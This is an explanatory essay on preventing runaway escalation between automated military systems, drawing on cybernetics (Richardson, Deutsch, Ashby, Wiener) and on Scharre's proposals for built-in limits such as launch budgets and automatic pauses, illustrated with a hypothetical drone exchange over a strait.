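# Preventing runaway escalation between automated military systems: homeostatic limits and adaptive boundaries

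## How automated responses can amplify each other

In runaway escalation between automated military systems, two opposing systems react to each other's moves, with each reaction larger than the last and faster than people can follow. The rapid form is called a flash war. Proposals to prevent it include automatic halts, operating limits built into the machines, time reserved for human decisions, and agreements between rivals. Many of them depend on a choice between two kinds of limit. A homeostatic limit is a fixed range that a variable, such as body temperature, must stay within for the system to survive. An adaptive boundary is a limit that the system revises as conditions change. The vocabulary comes from cybernetics, the study of self-regulation in machines, organisms and societies.

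In a hypothetical case, two states, A and B, face each other across a strait, and each keeps armed drones on patrol under software control. Each side's program launches three drones for every two that the other side adds. Detection, classification and launch take six seconds in total. A shift change on A's side goes wrong, and 16 extra drones are in the air before the old patrol has landed. Six seconds later, B's program launches 24 drones. A's program detects them and launches 36, B's responds with 54, and A's launches another 81. Twenty-four seconds after the error, 211 extra drones are over the strait without either government having decided to send them.

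Feedback links the launches: the effects of a system's action return to it and shape its next action. A's launch prompts B to launch, which prompts A to launch again. This feedback is amplifying, or positive in engineering terms, because each response makes the next one larger. Gain is the size of a response relative to the signal that caused it, here 1.5. Lag is the time between the signal and the response, here six seconds. Together, these values make the waves double in size about every ten seconds. Damping is anything that makes successive responses smaller. If both programs had launched one drone for every two launched by the other side, the waves would have shrunk from 16 drones to 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the exchange would have ended with 31 extra drones in the air.

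The outcome depends on the product of the two gains, so one side's restraint can damp the loop even if the other side answers each wave with a larger one. If A's gain stays at 1.5 and B's drops to 0.5, for example, the waves run 16, 8, 12, 6, 9, shrinking by a quarter with each full exchange.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) note in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that dozens of countries have for years defended their ships against missiles with fully autonomous close-in guns, which fire without a human decision on each shot. Two ships armed this way do not yet form a loop, because each gun fires at incoming missiles and its fire does not trigger the other ship's gun. In *The Second Cybernetics*, Maruyama (1963) illustrates this distinction with two companies, one selling iron and the other tools. They may trade for years without mutual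 causation, as long as the volume of trade in one direction does not affect the volume in the other.

Maruyama complained mainly that cybernetics had concentrated on deviation-counteracting processes, such as thermostats, body temperature and automatic steering, in which a departure from the normal state sets off changes that reduce it. He wanted equal attention for deviation-amplifying processes, which build up a small or accidental initial change, and he listed international conflicts among them. To tell the two apart, he counted the links in a loop where more of one thing means less of the next. The loop is counteracting if the number is odd and amplifying if it is even or zero. The strait has no such links, so it counts as amplifying. The count gives a loop's direction but not its strength, so gain also matters. At a gain of 0.5, the strait still has no opposing links, but the waves die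 away.

He also argued that a city may grow on a uniform plain wherever one farmer happened to settle first, so a historian who looks for the reason in the soil there will find nothing. An inquiry into the strait would face the same problem. The shift change explains why the exchange began that evening, but the rule of three for two explains why it reached 211 drones.

Runaway is amplifying feedback that continues until something outside the loop, or a physical limit, stops it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Deviation Amplifying Feedback*, a short dictionary entry credited to Krippendorff, lists three ways such a process can end: the system breaks up, it runs to a new limit, or its structure changes. Over the strait, a battle might break out, both sides might run out of aircraft to launch, or someone might rewrite the rule.

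### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, put the same idea into a pair of equations. Let x and y be the levels of arms of two states, and let x' and y' be their rates of change:

x' = ky − ax + g

y' = lx − by + h

The terms k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The terms a and b measure how much the fatigue and expense of maintaining its own arms restrain each state. The constants g and h represent grievances that would lead a state to arm even if its neighbour were unarmed. Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, finds enigmatic. Richardson's description fits software with a fixed response rule better than it fits a government cabinet.

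If the two states are identical, the pair of equations reduces to one, x' = (k − a)x + g. With restraint a = 0.5, reaction k = 0.4 and grievance g = 1, this becomes x' = 1 − 0.1x, and arms level off at x = 10. Starting from zero, each side reaches 6.3 after ten units of time and 9.9 after fifty. A modest increase in k, to 0.6, makes growth unlimited. The equation is then x' = 1 + 0.1x, which has no equilibrium at any positive level. Growth approaches a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, doubling arms about every seven units. From the same start, each side reaches 17 after ten units and nearly 1,500 after fifty.

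A race between unequal states is stable when the product of their restraint terms exceeds the product of their reaction terms (ab > kl). As in the strait, a side that reacts weakly can make up for one that reacts strongly. With a and b both at 0.5, the race is stable at k = 0.9 and l = 0.2, because kl is 0.18 and ab is 0.25. A stable race can still settle at a high level. In the symmetric case the resting level is g/(a − k), so with g = 1 and a = 0.5, the race settles at 20 when k is 0.45 and at 100 when k is 0.49.

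The stability condition does not include grievance. The Florida State University lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that two contented states, with g and h both negative, can therefore still enter an arms race. With k = 0.6 and g = −1, for example, x' = 0.1x − 1. Arms fall to zero if both sides start at 8 but grow without limit if both start at 12, although neither side wishes the other any harm. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame as aggressive intent is defensiveness, which his model represents as a high k or l.

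Richardson also tried a version of his arms race model in which each state reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. This version is stable however strongly the states react, as long as there is some restraint. Richardson found it inadequate as a description because arms races do occur. It is more promising as a rule for software, because a program that closes a gap and then stops is much less prone to runaway escalation than one that always tries to exceed its rival's level.

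### What lag does to correction

Suppose now that somebody outside the exchange tries to bring it under control. The excess x (drones above the normal patrol, say) grows at rate r, and a supervisor withdraws drones in proportion to the excess seen a time T earlier:

x'(t) = rx(t) − Kx(t − T)

With no lag, a correction succeeds whenever its strength K is above the growth rate r. With a lag of T, no value of K succeeds unless rT is below 1. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove this as an example in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, a wider study of control under delay. For a process that doubles every ten seconds, r is about 0.069 per second, so the lag must be under about 14 seconds.

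A delayed correction can fail by being too weak or too strong. If it is too weak, it never catches up with the growth, because it responds to observations from T seconds earlier, when the excess was smaller. If it is too strong, it catches up but keeps withdrawing drones for T seconds after the excess has gone, then has to reverse the overshoot, and the swings get larger. The range of workable strengths narrows as the lag increases, and no strength works once rT reaches 1. A stronger correction tolerates less lag, so a commander who compensates for a late response with a more forceful one makes the problem worse. In the ten-second case, the paper's formula allows a lag of 13.5 seconds when K is 1.1 times r, 8.7 seconds when K is twice r, and 4 seconds when K is five times r.

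The 14-second limit on lag also leaves no margin for error. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) recommends keeping growth rate times lag below about 0.33 so that control can cope with disturbances and an imperfect model, which lowers the limit to less than 5 seconds. He gives the example of balancing a stick upright. A person with a neural lag of 0.07 seconds needs a stick longer than half a metre, because a shorter one falls too fast, while a camera-guided machine with a lag of 0.02 seconds can balance one of about four centimetres. He also lists limits on the size and rate of any corrective action. If the operators of the drones over the strait can recall at most five a second, growth of 7 per cent a second overtakes them at about 72 extra drones, even with no lag.

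Real lags are rarely fixed, and a correction may draw on both fresh and stale reports. According to *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009), a loop that is stable with a single fixed lag stays stable when its lags are spread around the same average.

To get past the threshold, Kunisch and Rodrigues base the correction on a forecast of where the process will be when the correction takes effect. Control engineers call this lead, and the political scientist Karl W. Deutsch applied it, along with gain and lag, to governments. The forecast needs a known lag and a good model of the process, which over the strait includes the other side's software.

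An outright halt is not subject to the condition, because nobody has to match the correction to the excess. If a rule grounds all further launches, growth ends whether the order comes after two seconds or two hours. Circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt or slow activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, work on this principle. US stock markets adopted them after the crash of October 1987, long before the rapid crash of May 2010. But a halt cannot undo the growth that came before it. With a doubling time of ten seconds, a halt 30 seconds late allows an eightfold rise, and one a minute late allows a 64-fold rise. Five minutes allow thirty doublings, a factor of about a billion, so in practice all available aircraft would have launched long before the order arrived.

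Lag can also destabilize the arms race itself. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, put the same lag into the reaction and restraint terms of Richardson's equations. They found that even a race with ab > kl, which is stable without lag, becomes unstable once the lag passes a threshold. For a = 0.5 and k = 0.4, their formula gives a threshold of about 1.75 units of time, a third of what a 1978 analysis had implied. They conclude that slow decisions aggravate an arms race, and that beyond the threshold peace is impossible even if both sides want it.

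That conclusion is too sweeping, because their model delays both self-restraint and the reaction to the rival, and only the first delay can cause instability by itself. If only the restraint is late, stability fails at a lag of about 2.1 units, according to the formula that Kunisch and Rodrigues use. If only the reaction is late, stability never fails, however long the lag. This follows from a theorem by Hayes, on which *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* relies, that guarantees stability whenever the undelayed term is stronger than the delayed one. In the unstable race with k = 0.6, a reaction lag of five units slows the growth rate from 0.1 to about 0.026 and lengthens the doubling time from 7 units to 26. Over the strait, a reaction lag of a minute instead of six seconds would likewise lengthen the doubling time, to about 100 seconds.

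### Three loops at different speeds

"Escalation" covers at least three processes, and a control that suits one may be useless in another. Smith borrows a comparison from the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs: a submarine hunts a particular ship within a single encounter, while submarine designers and ship designers learn from each other's successes over decades. Crises fall between these two timescales, with governments raising alert levels, dispersing forces and watching the other side do the same. The lag condition therefore sets a different deadline for each loop.

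| Loop | What grows | Doubling time | Longest lag for a proportional correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Launches and shots | 10 seconds (the strait) | 14 seconds |
| Crisis and alert | Forces at high readiness | 12 hours (assumed) | 17 hours |
| Arms build-up | Military spending above a base level | 11 months (Europe, 1909–13) | 16 months |

Ministers can meet, argue and telephone their opponents within 17 hours, but an officer with 14 seconds can perhaps only read a display and press a button. The officer would lose most of those 14 seconds under Åström's stricter margin.

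Richardson tested his model of the build-up on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted the yearly increase against the total and got a nearly straight line with a slope of about 0.73 a year, though from only four points. The line started from a base of about £195 million, which he attributed to good will between the alliances. Restraint in this loop is also slow. Raine, Burghes and Borrie (2008), in *Arms Races*, suggest that it works on the time scale of a parliament's lifetime. For a five-year parliament, the restraint coefficient *a* is about 0.2 a year, so two equal rivals stay stable only if each reacts to the other at less than that rate.

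Later data fit Richardson's model less well, and Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern appeared to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Even when two countries' military budgets grow together, the countries may not be reacting to each other, since domestic pressures or a shared fear of a third country could produce the same growth. The equations therefore show what a reaction loop would do better than they show how governments have behaved. This weakness matters less for the engagement loop, because its response rule is written in code and an engineer can read the gain from it.

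The loops also feed into one another. Shots exchanged in seconds can set off an alert that lasts for days. A higher alert may loosen the rules under which machines fire, which in effect raises their gain. The years-long competition determines how many weapons are ready and how quickly they respond.

### What the linear models leave out

All these equations are linear, so doubling the signal doubles the response. Real responses level off when aircraft or money run out, or jump when a threshold is crossed. Faria and Martynyuk show that once a delayed arms race has lost its stability, its course depends on how hostility changes as arms increase. The race can settle into repeating cycles if hostility tapers off at high levels of arms, but if hostility accelerates, a small accident near the balance point can send the race out of control.

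Adding a third state can undo a stable balance between two. If three identical states have the coefficients that made two states' arms settle at 10 (a = 0.5 and k = 0.4), any two of them alone would be stable. But when each reacts to the arms of both others, all three arsenals grow at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time.

Richardson's model also leaves out strategy, as Intriligator (1964) pointed out in *Some simple models of arms races*. His remedy was to draw curves of each side's best weapons stock given the other's stock, so that each side chooses its level rather than reacting automatically. In Richardson's equations, the coefficients k and l stay fixed, but an opponent who has worked out the three-for-two rule can send up decoys to trigger it, or change their own rule partway through. As Smith notes, quoting three conflict researchers, the model also doesn't include any decision to use force.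 It describes only how quickly two arsenals grow, or two swarms gather over a strait.

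## Karl Deutsch's account of self-steering and its limits

Karl Deutsch (1912–1992) was the political scientist who applied the concepts of gain, lag and lead to governments. He grew up in Prague, where he led anti-Nazi student groups, and stayed in the United States after the Munich agreement of 1938. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology he befriended Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Taylor and Russett (2020) report in *Karl W. Deutsch* that Wiener came to the Deutsch home every Sunday and that Deutsch's cybernetic work owed much to their conversations.

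In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), Deutsch proposed looking at government as a problem of steering more than of power. Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren* ("Calculating government"), contrasts this with Thomas Hobbes, who described the state in terms of geometry and mechanics some 300 years earlier. A mechanical state acts through the force of its parts, while a steering system also needs information about its current position, its goal and the results of its last action. A government with ample force can therefore fail because reports reach it late or nobody in it reads them.

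### Load, lag, gain and lead

Deutsch modelled self-steering on the pursuit of a moving target, such as an anti-aircraft gun following an aeroplane. Success depends on lag, gain, lead and load (the speed and extent of the target's movements relative to the pursuer). He held that load and lag always reduce the chance of success, while lead always improves it. Gain helps up to a point, after which the pursuer overshoots and does worse.

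Suppose a government wants to match its neighbour's troops on a disputed border, and the neighbour is sending another 1,000 a day. Reports take three days to arrive. Each day, the government compares the latest report with its own strength and sends enough troops to close half the difference. It makes no forecast. Its real shortfall then settles at a constant level:

shortfall = load × (1/gain + lag − lead)

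| Case | Load (troops a day) | Lag (days) | Gain | Lead (days) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 5,000 |
| The neighbour speeds up | 2,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Reports arrive sooner | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3,000 |
| The government responds more strongly | 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4,000 |
| The government forecasts correctly | 1,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2,000 |

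In the starting case, the government can see only 2,000 of the 5,000 missing troops, because the other 3,000 arrived after the latest report. With a gain above 1, it sends more troops than the visible difference and then has to withdraw some. With a gain above 2, each correction creates a larger error than the one it was meant to fix, so the swings grow.

A lead of five days would close the gap completely, but only while the neighbour keeps to its pattern. If the neighbour stops, the government doesn't learn of it for three days, and by then it has sent about 3,000 troops too many, in response to moves the neighbour never made. Deutsch's definition excludes this case because he counted only accurate prediction as lead, but a government can't know in advance which of its predictions will be accurate.

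The formula also assumes that the neighbour does not react to the troops the government sends. If each side wants to stay 1,000 troops ahead of the other, no pair of deployments satisfies both, and any progress one side makes adds to the other's load. Deutsch distinguished this amplifying feedback from goal-seeking feedback, in which information about the remaining error reduces the action as the target gets closer. His advice on gain therefore applies only to pursuit, because a stronger response between two rivals speeds up the runaway escalation.

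### Changing the goal, and failing to

Deutsch thought that governments, unlike homing torpedoes, could change their goals as well as correct their course. In this process, which he called goal-changing feedback, the results of past actions alter the internal arrangements that set the goal. On the disputed border, a government that learns in this way might stop matching troops and propose a demilitarized strip. Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, identifies the ability this requires, which Deutsch called the "creative intelligence function". This is the capacity to combine information into new patterns, and to invent and carry out fundamentally new policies when conditions change.

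Deutsch ended the book with what he called a politics of growth. In *The Power of Networks*, Hayward Alker, a political scientist who knew Deutsch, writes that the measures of growth Deutsch proposed include self-determination, the ability to change goals, and a system's ability to resist the self-preoccupation that comes with size.

Deutsch's term self-closure describes a failure in which a system gives its own memories, doctrines and earlier decisions priority over messages from outside. He described power as "the ability to afford not to learn", so strong states are especially prone to self-closure. Taylor and Russett report that he called the Soviet Union "all mouth and no ear". In a passage that Alker quotes, he defined extreme nationalism similarly, saying that an ideology is extreme to the degree that its preferred messages override urgent and relevant messages from reality.

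Deutsch deplored closure and wanted to measure it. *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch* (Merritt, Russett and Dahl, 2001) describes his indicator as the ratio of a country's internal to its external communications and transactions over time. The trend is more useful than the level, since a large country will trade and correspond with itself more than a small one does. But even the trend doesn't show whether anyone acted on the messages counted. A command centre could receive every available foreign signal and still be closed in Deutsch's sense if its software scored each one against fixed assumptions about the enemy.

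Openness also has drawbacks. Merritt and colleagues explain that Deutsch saw every new connection between societies as a source of load. When two states merge, the transactions between them multiply, and if their common government cannot handle the extra work, frustration and hostility may follow. He therefore thought that a premature attempt at world government could cause the wars it was meant to prevent. The same reasoning applies to rivals who connect their command systems to avoid accidents, because somebody has to deal with the messages. Deutsch also doubted that size brings intelligence. In a passage Alker quotes, he wrote that Hobbes's Leviathan "may thus be more slow-witted than his components".

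The pairing of "homeostatic limits" and "adaptive boundaries" appears to be a later reader's summary of Deutsch, not his own terminology. When Deutsch discussed a boundary, he usually meant the edge of a people or a political system, which he located where communication becomes sparser. His discussions of the limits of states and federations concerned how much they could hold together and manage.

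The summary has some basis in his work. The closest passage to a fixed range is in *Die Schritte zum Krieg* ("The steps to war"), an article Deutsch wrote with the German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas (Deutsch and Senghaas, 1970). The article defines a need as an inner imbalance strong enough to make a system act or search until the imbalance is gone, and a goal as the relation to its surroundings in which the system comes to relative rest. *The Nerves of Government* also ranks survival above immediate satisfaction, so a system should abandon a goal that would destroy it. Deutsch's ideas of goal-changing feedback and the politics of growth, by contrast, support a limit that a system can revise. He cared more about these ideas because he thought a return to equilibrium was too narrow an aim for politics, but he gave no rule for deciding which limits a government may revise and which it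 must leave alone.

### Ashby's two loops

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave both ideas a precise form. His *Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) defines survival through essential variables, such as body temperature, that must stay within assigned limits. Let M₁ to Mₖ be all the states in which a mouse is alive, and let C be the effect of its surroundings, possibly including a cat. The mouse survives if C turns each of these states into one on the same list. Ashby noticed that this is also the condition for a stable set, so any theorem about stability can serve as a theorem about survival.

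*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper that applies classical cybernetics to AI agents. It writes the condition as x(t) ∈ Ω for all t ≥ 0, where x is the state of the system and Ω, the homeostatic limit, is the region in which the system remains viable. In the strait from the previous section, the limit might be at most 60 extra drones in the air. The first loop in Ashby's scheme responds to ordinary disturbances and keeps the system inside Ω.

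A second, slower loop takes over when the first one fails. Ashby called this arrangement ultrastability, and in 1948 he built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate it. The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose movement affected the other three. If a magnet strayed too far from the centre, a switch in that unit moved to another of its 25 positions and changed how the unit responded. The four switches had 390,625 possible combinations, and the machine kept switching until it found one that held all four magnets near the centre. In *Closed Loop* (1991), a newsletter on control theory, Wayne Hershberger similarly describes adaptation as "slow" control that keeps reshuffling the parts of a system until the error is back within tolerable limits.

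An adaptive boundary belongs to this second loop. In the case of the strait, the first loop is the launch program. The second loop can change the program's settings, such as how many drones it launches in response to two from the other side, or how close an aircraft may come before the program treats it as a threat.

Ashby's second loop does not change the range of the essential variables. A person who moves to a hot country changes clothes and working hours but still needs a body temperature near 37 °C. Wang and colleagues cite Ashby but depart from him here, because their slow loop restructures Ω itself when the system keeps crossing the boundary. That can make sense for their main subject, software agents that write code or operate computers. An agent that keeps failing the same check may have misunderstood its task, and they recommend that it then reformulate the goal or refer it to a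 person. Over the strait, restructuring Ω would mean raising the ceiling from 60 drones to 90 because the program kept breaking it, and an opponent could learn to push the ceiling up. In Ashby's version, the range stays fixed, so it can still be used to test whether each new setting works.

The second loop also works poorly in an emergency, because it starts only after a breach. Suppose A's software cuts its gain from 1.5 to 0.5 once more than 60 extra drones are in the air. The first three waves, of 16, 24 and 36, bring the total to 76 and trigger the change. The exchange is now stable, since the product of the two gains is 0.75, but B responds to the 36 with 54, A sends 27, and the total approaches 400 before it levels off. If A cuts its gain to zero instead, B's 54 are the last to launch and the total stops at 130, still more than twice the ceiling. To stay below 60, A would need a much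 lower trigger. At 20, for example, it would send nothing after B's first response, and the total would end at 40.

Finding a good setting by trial takes longer still. Suppose A doesn't know B's gain and picks its own at random from 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Only the two lowest settings damp the exchange, so A needs three tries on average. If each try lasts one full 12-second exchange, the search takes 36 seconds, long enough for the waves to grow elevenfold at the original rate. Ashby's machine could fail thousands of times because a magnet swinging too far did it no harm. A military system can learn this way in simulations and exercises, or from small breaches that stay well short of fatal, but not from the event the limit is meant to prevent.

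### How much a controller can handle

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a different kind of limit. Variety is the logarithm of the number of states an observer can tell apart. If disturbances have variety V(E) and the regulator's responses have variety V(R), the variety left in the outcome is at least V(E) − V(R). If an opponent has 64 distinct ways to provoke (six bits) and a defender has eight distinct responses (three bits), at least three bits remain, or eight different outcomes. An officer who can only press a button or leave it alone has one bit, so at least five bits remain, or 32 outcomes.

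A regulator does not always need as much variety as its environment to control it completely, because one response can work against many disturbances, as a wall does against many kinds of animal. Wang and colleagues conclude that complete control does need that much variety, but Ashby's result assumes that no single response produces the same outcome against two different disturbances. An order that grounds every drone likewise ends A's own launches whatever the provocation was. Its weakness is that A responds to a decoy and a real attack in the same way.

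Force is only one part of a controller's capacity. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, extend requisite variety to time and reach, so a system with many weapons can still lack variety if it has too little time to react. Wang and colleagues add that a regulator fails, however good its rules, if corrective information cannot reach it as fast as the disturbances require.

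### Wiener's warning and the fears about military networks

Wiener had applied the point about time to machines and their owners in his 1960 *Science* article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". He disputed the reassurance that a machine could do nothing its makers did not understand, pointing out that a draughts program had already learned to beat the man who wrote it. Because machines act so much faster than people, he argued, human criticism of a machine's decision may come long after it could make any difference. He compared the overseer to a driver who sees a wall too late to stop. If people cannot intervene once a machine has started, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want. He warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing everything its country cared about, including national survival.

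Wiener's remedy only partly works for two interacting systems. In the strait, each program does what its owner asked, and either one might be harmless against a rival that didn't respond. The danger comes from their interaction, so checking each program separately would miss it.

Deutsch and Senghaas describe war as the result of a failure to coordinate the behaviour of two or more actors when a major need of at least one is at stake. The failure doesn't require hostility. They write that two absent-minded people can collide, and so can two absent-minded drivers or governments. Anything that makes two actors more dependent on each other's behaviour increases their need to coordinate, usually without increasing their ability to do so. Deutsch and Senghaas observe that closer political and economic cooperation has often come with a higher risk of conflict, even civil war. Opposing automated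 patrols are an extreme case, because each responds to the other's last move within seconds and they have no way to coordinate.

They add that only one side may have to adjust, as could happen over the strait. However, their scheme is conceptual, and they concede that no major theory of war and peace yet meets their standards.

Alker did most of the work linking Deutsch to military networks. James Der Derian, a scholar of war and media, had asked what Deutsch would have said about the power and pathology of networks, including military "command, control, communication and computers". In *The powers and pathologies of networks*, Alker (2011) answers by contrasting open networks, which can learn from outside, with closed ones. The dangers he discusses include computer networks programmed with game theory, and he asks how far partly automated security systems protect life at all.

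Alker's best evidence of Deutsch's own views is general. He cites Deutsch's argument that communities of peaceful states tend to break up under excessive military commitments, and quotes a remark from 1979: "The more militarization, the more tyranny and risk of error". These passages show that Deutsch thought militarized societies make more mistakes, but they don't explain how machines could escalate a conflict rapidly. That explanation requires combining his concepts of closure and amplifying feedback, as Alker does. Alker also reports that Deutsch shared Wiener's dislike of the outlook behind crusades and holy wars, which Wiener called Manichaean because it treats the other side as simply evil. Software that classifies every ambiguous contact as hostile has the same assumption built into its response rules.

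### Whether governments literally adapt

Thorson (1973), in *Adaptation and Foreign Policy Theory*, reviewed the popular idea that nations adapt to their environments as cells do, citing Deutsch among others, and found it "largely metaphorical". Calling a nation adaptive in this loose sense means only that it manages to get along. Thorson objected in particular that the idea confuses adaptive behaviour with behaviour produced by an adaptive mechanism. A mechanism built to learn can learn the wrong thing, and a nation may survive through luck or because its rivals are weak.

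Thorson's objection to goals is at least as serious. The steering model needs a target, but foreign policy often emerges from bargaining among officials who want different things. He suggested that national goals may work better as constraints on policy than as objectives. He cited Daniel Ellsberg, who summarized American aims in Vietnam as not losing the rest of the country to communism before the next election. That aim rules out some policies but doesn't provide a target to steer toward.

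Thorson wanted to keep the approach, but asked its users to identify five parts: an inner environment that has goals, an outer environment, a channel for observing the outer environment, a channel for acting on it, and an image of it for testing policies in advance. He also showed why records of actions and replies are not enough. In his example, a country's friendliness rises by one after a friendly act and falls by one after an unfriendly act. Two unfriendly acts take it from 0 to −2 but from 1 to −1. An observer who doesn't know the starting state sees the same treatment produce different results, and may conclude that the country behaves at random. A military that tries to infer a rival's gain from its past responses faces the same problem if it cannot see the rival's alert level.

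Deutsch and Wiener had tried to make the metaphor literal. Alker found their unfinished, unpublished model of how two nations pay attention and respond to each other, but they had far too little data to estimate its five pages of matrix equations. Powell later began a computer model of the US Congress along Deutsch's lines, which she described as an initial effort. Geoghegan and Pangaro (2008) claim much more for Ashby's formal scheme, using it to derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a company to remain viable in a changing market. These include processes for recognizing the limits of the company's present language and introducing new languages. The derivation may be valid, but a manager still has to decide what counts as a new language, so Thorson's complaint still applies at that step.

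Gadinger and Peters offer a more modest reply in the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs*, where they describe feedback in foreign policy as a process in which a state's actions change its international surroundings, and those changes then affect its later decisions. They trace this process through the American War on Terror and argue that such loops can reinforce themselves. This use of feedback is literal, because historians can look for each event in the loop, and it doesn't require a nation to have a single goal. But they emphasize that the process is non-linear and indeterminate, which makes it hard to estimate a gain or rely on a lead.

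Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, brings the argument to AI. He studies structural risks, which arise from the way AI and its social surroundings shape each other, and he treats "deleterious feedback loops" as a separate category because they influence escalation. In one loop, each side's distrust of the other's autonomous weapons raises tensions and leads to more such weapons. Another resembles Deutsch's self-closure. Kilian argues that when a system's outputs return as its inputs, past choices reinforce themselves and the range of options narrows, which could be disastrous if the system makes important decisions. His historical evidence is weaker. He presents Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War as a first use that drew in all sides, but the United States responded by declaring war, which was one large step rather than a series of growing responses.

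The case is easier to make in the 2026 papers because their subject is software. An automated patrol has all five of Thorson's parts, which are hard to find in a foreign ministry. Its sensors observe, its launchers act, its program contains the goal, its stored tracks are an image of the airspace, and an engineer can time the lag. But Wang and colleagues offer design principles and worked recommendations rather than experimental results, so they make it plausible that cybernetics fits such systems without showing that it makes them safer. Thorson's 1973 objection still applies in full to the ministers who buy the patrols and set their rules.

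Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a definition meant to cover both people and machines. Control in this sense requires the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough variety, and sufficient agreement between the goals of different parts. They argue that disruption alone can make people lose control, without any AI gaining it. The strait fits this description. Every sensor and launcher works, but each of the two programs must outnumber the other, which only one can do, and neither government can change that goal within six seconds.

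## The case for limits built into the machines

If neither government can change its program's goal within six seconds, any restraint has to be built into the software before the exchange starts. This argument owes most to Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) measures the danger by a system's damage potential, the harm it could do after it fails and before an operator corrects it. Damage potential rises with the hazard of the weapon, the delay before correction, the speed of engagements, the ammunition on board and the area within reach.

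Suppose a faulty missile battery carries 20 missiles and fires one every five seconds. It will have fired about six if an operator cuts it off after 30 seconds, and all 20 if the operator takes two minutes. Any further delay makes no difference because the battery is empty. A built-in limit works like a smaller magazine. If the software locks the battery after four shots, it can fire only four missiles, however slow the operator is. Scharre also argues that because identical machines share identical flaws, a military should add up the potential damage from every machine of that type in use.

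Where time allows, Scharre prefers to have a person approve each engagement, so that one mistake doesn't carry over into the next engagement. But he accepts that a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. For such cases he looks to stock exchanges, whose regulators added new circuit breakers after the 2010 crash. He writes that war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'", so militaries must build their own fail-safes.

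He has since become more pessimistic, if anything. He repeated in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the market's fail-safes, and in CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) he expected military competition to end in war at machine speed, beyond human control. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, and her summary lists circuit breakers as vital. But in the interview he says that he sees no good way to halt a war as regulators halt a market, and that he doesn't know how anyone would put a speed limit on warfare. Much of this doubt concerns a halt that binds both sides, whereas a limit that one side builds into its own machines needs no arbiter.

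In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton are more critical of human oversight, arguing that a person in the loop may only delay escalation. A commander with minutes to respond to an alarm about Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land between Belarus and Kaliningrad, has no time to verify it and will tend to approve whatever the software recommends. They add that investors who stepped in during the 2010 crash made it worse by selling.

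The premise is stronger for some weapons than for others. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) quotes Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Tousley was not worried about a flash war with physical weapons, because even a hypersonic missile takes 20 minutes to fly 700 miles. He said things go wrong in milliseconds only in cyberspace and electronic warfare. But the flight time mostly helps the target, which can see the missile coming. It helps the side that fired only if that side can call the missile off. Still, if Tousley is right, the case for machine-speed limits is strongest in cyberspace, where no crew could step in.

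The proposals rely on five mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What the system measures | What triggers it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on time, area and number | The clock, its own position, its own shots or launches | One of them reaches a preset value | The weapon stops or disables itself |
| Cap on response | The size or rate of its own response | The program calculates a response above the cap | It sends only the capped amount |
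| Automatic pause | Activity on both sides | Activity crosses a threshold | Offensive action stops or shrinks, and sensors stay on |
| Lost-communication default | Messages from the operator | Silence for longer than a set time | The weapon switches to a preset mode |
| Run-time assurance | Distance from an unsafe state | The system is about to leave its safe range | A monitor changes or replaces the command |

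### Limits on time, area and number

A single-use munition has the strictest limit on the number of attacks, so it can make only one mistake. Scharre compares the Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radars on its own, with a hypothetical reusable drone that does the same job. The drone could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. He also describes a limit on area in the American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and draws a no-fire sector around them, and a person still has to confirm each target.

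A limit on the number of drones over the strait could be a launch budget. Suppose neither program may put more than 40 extra drones in the air without new authorization from a person. After A mistakenly launches 16, B launches 24. A's rule calls for 36, but A has only 24 left, so it launches those. B's rule then calls for 36, but B launches its remaining 16, and the exchange ends after 18 seconds with 80 extra drones in the air. If only A has a budget, B launches the full 36. The exchange still ends, because A launches nothing more for B to respond to, but A has 40 extra drones in the air and B has 60.

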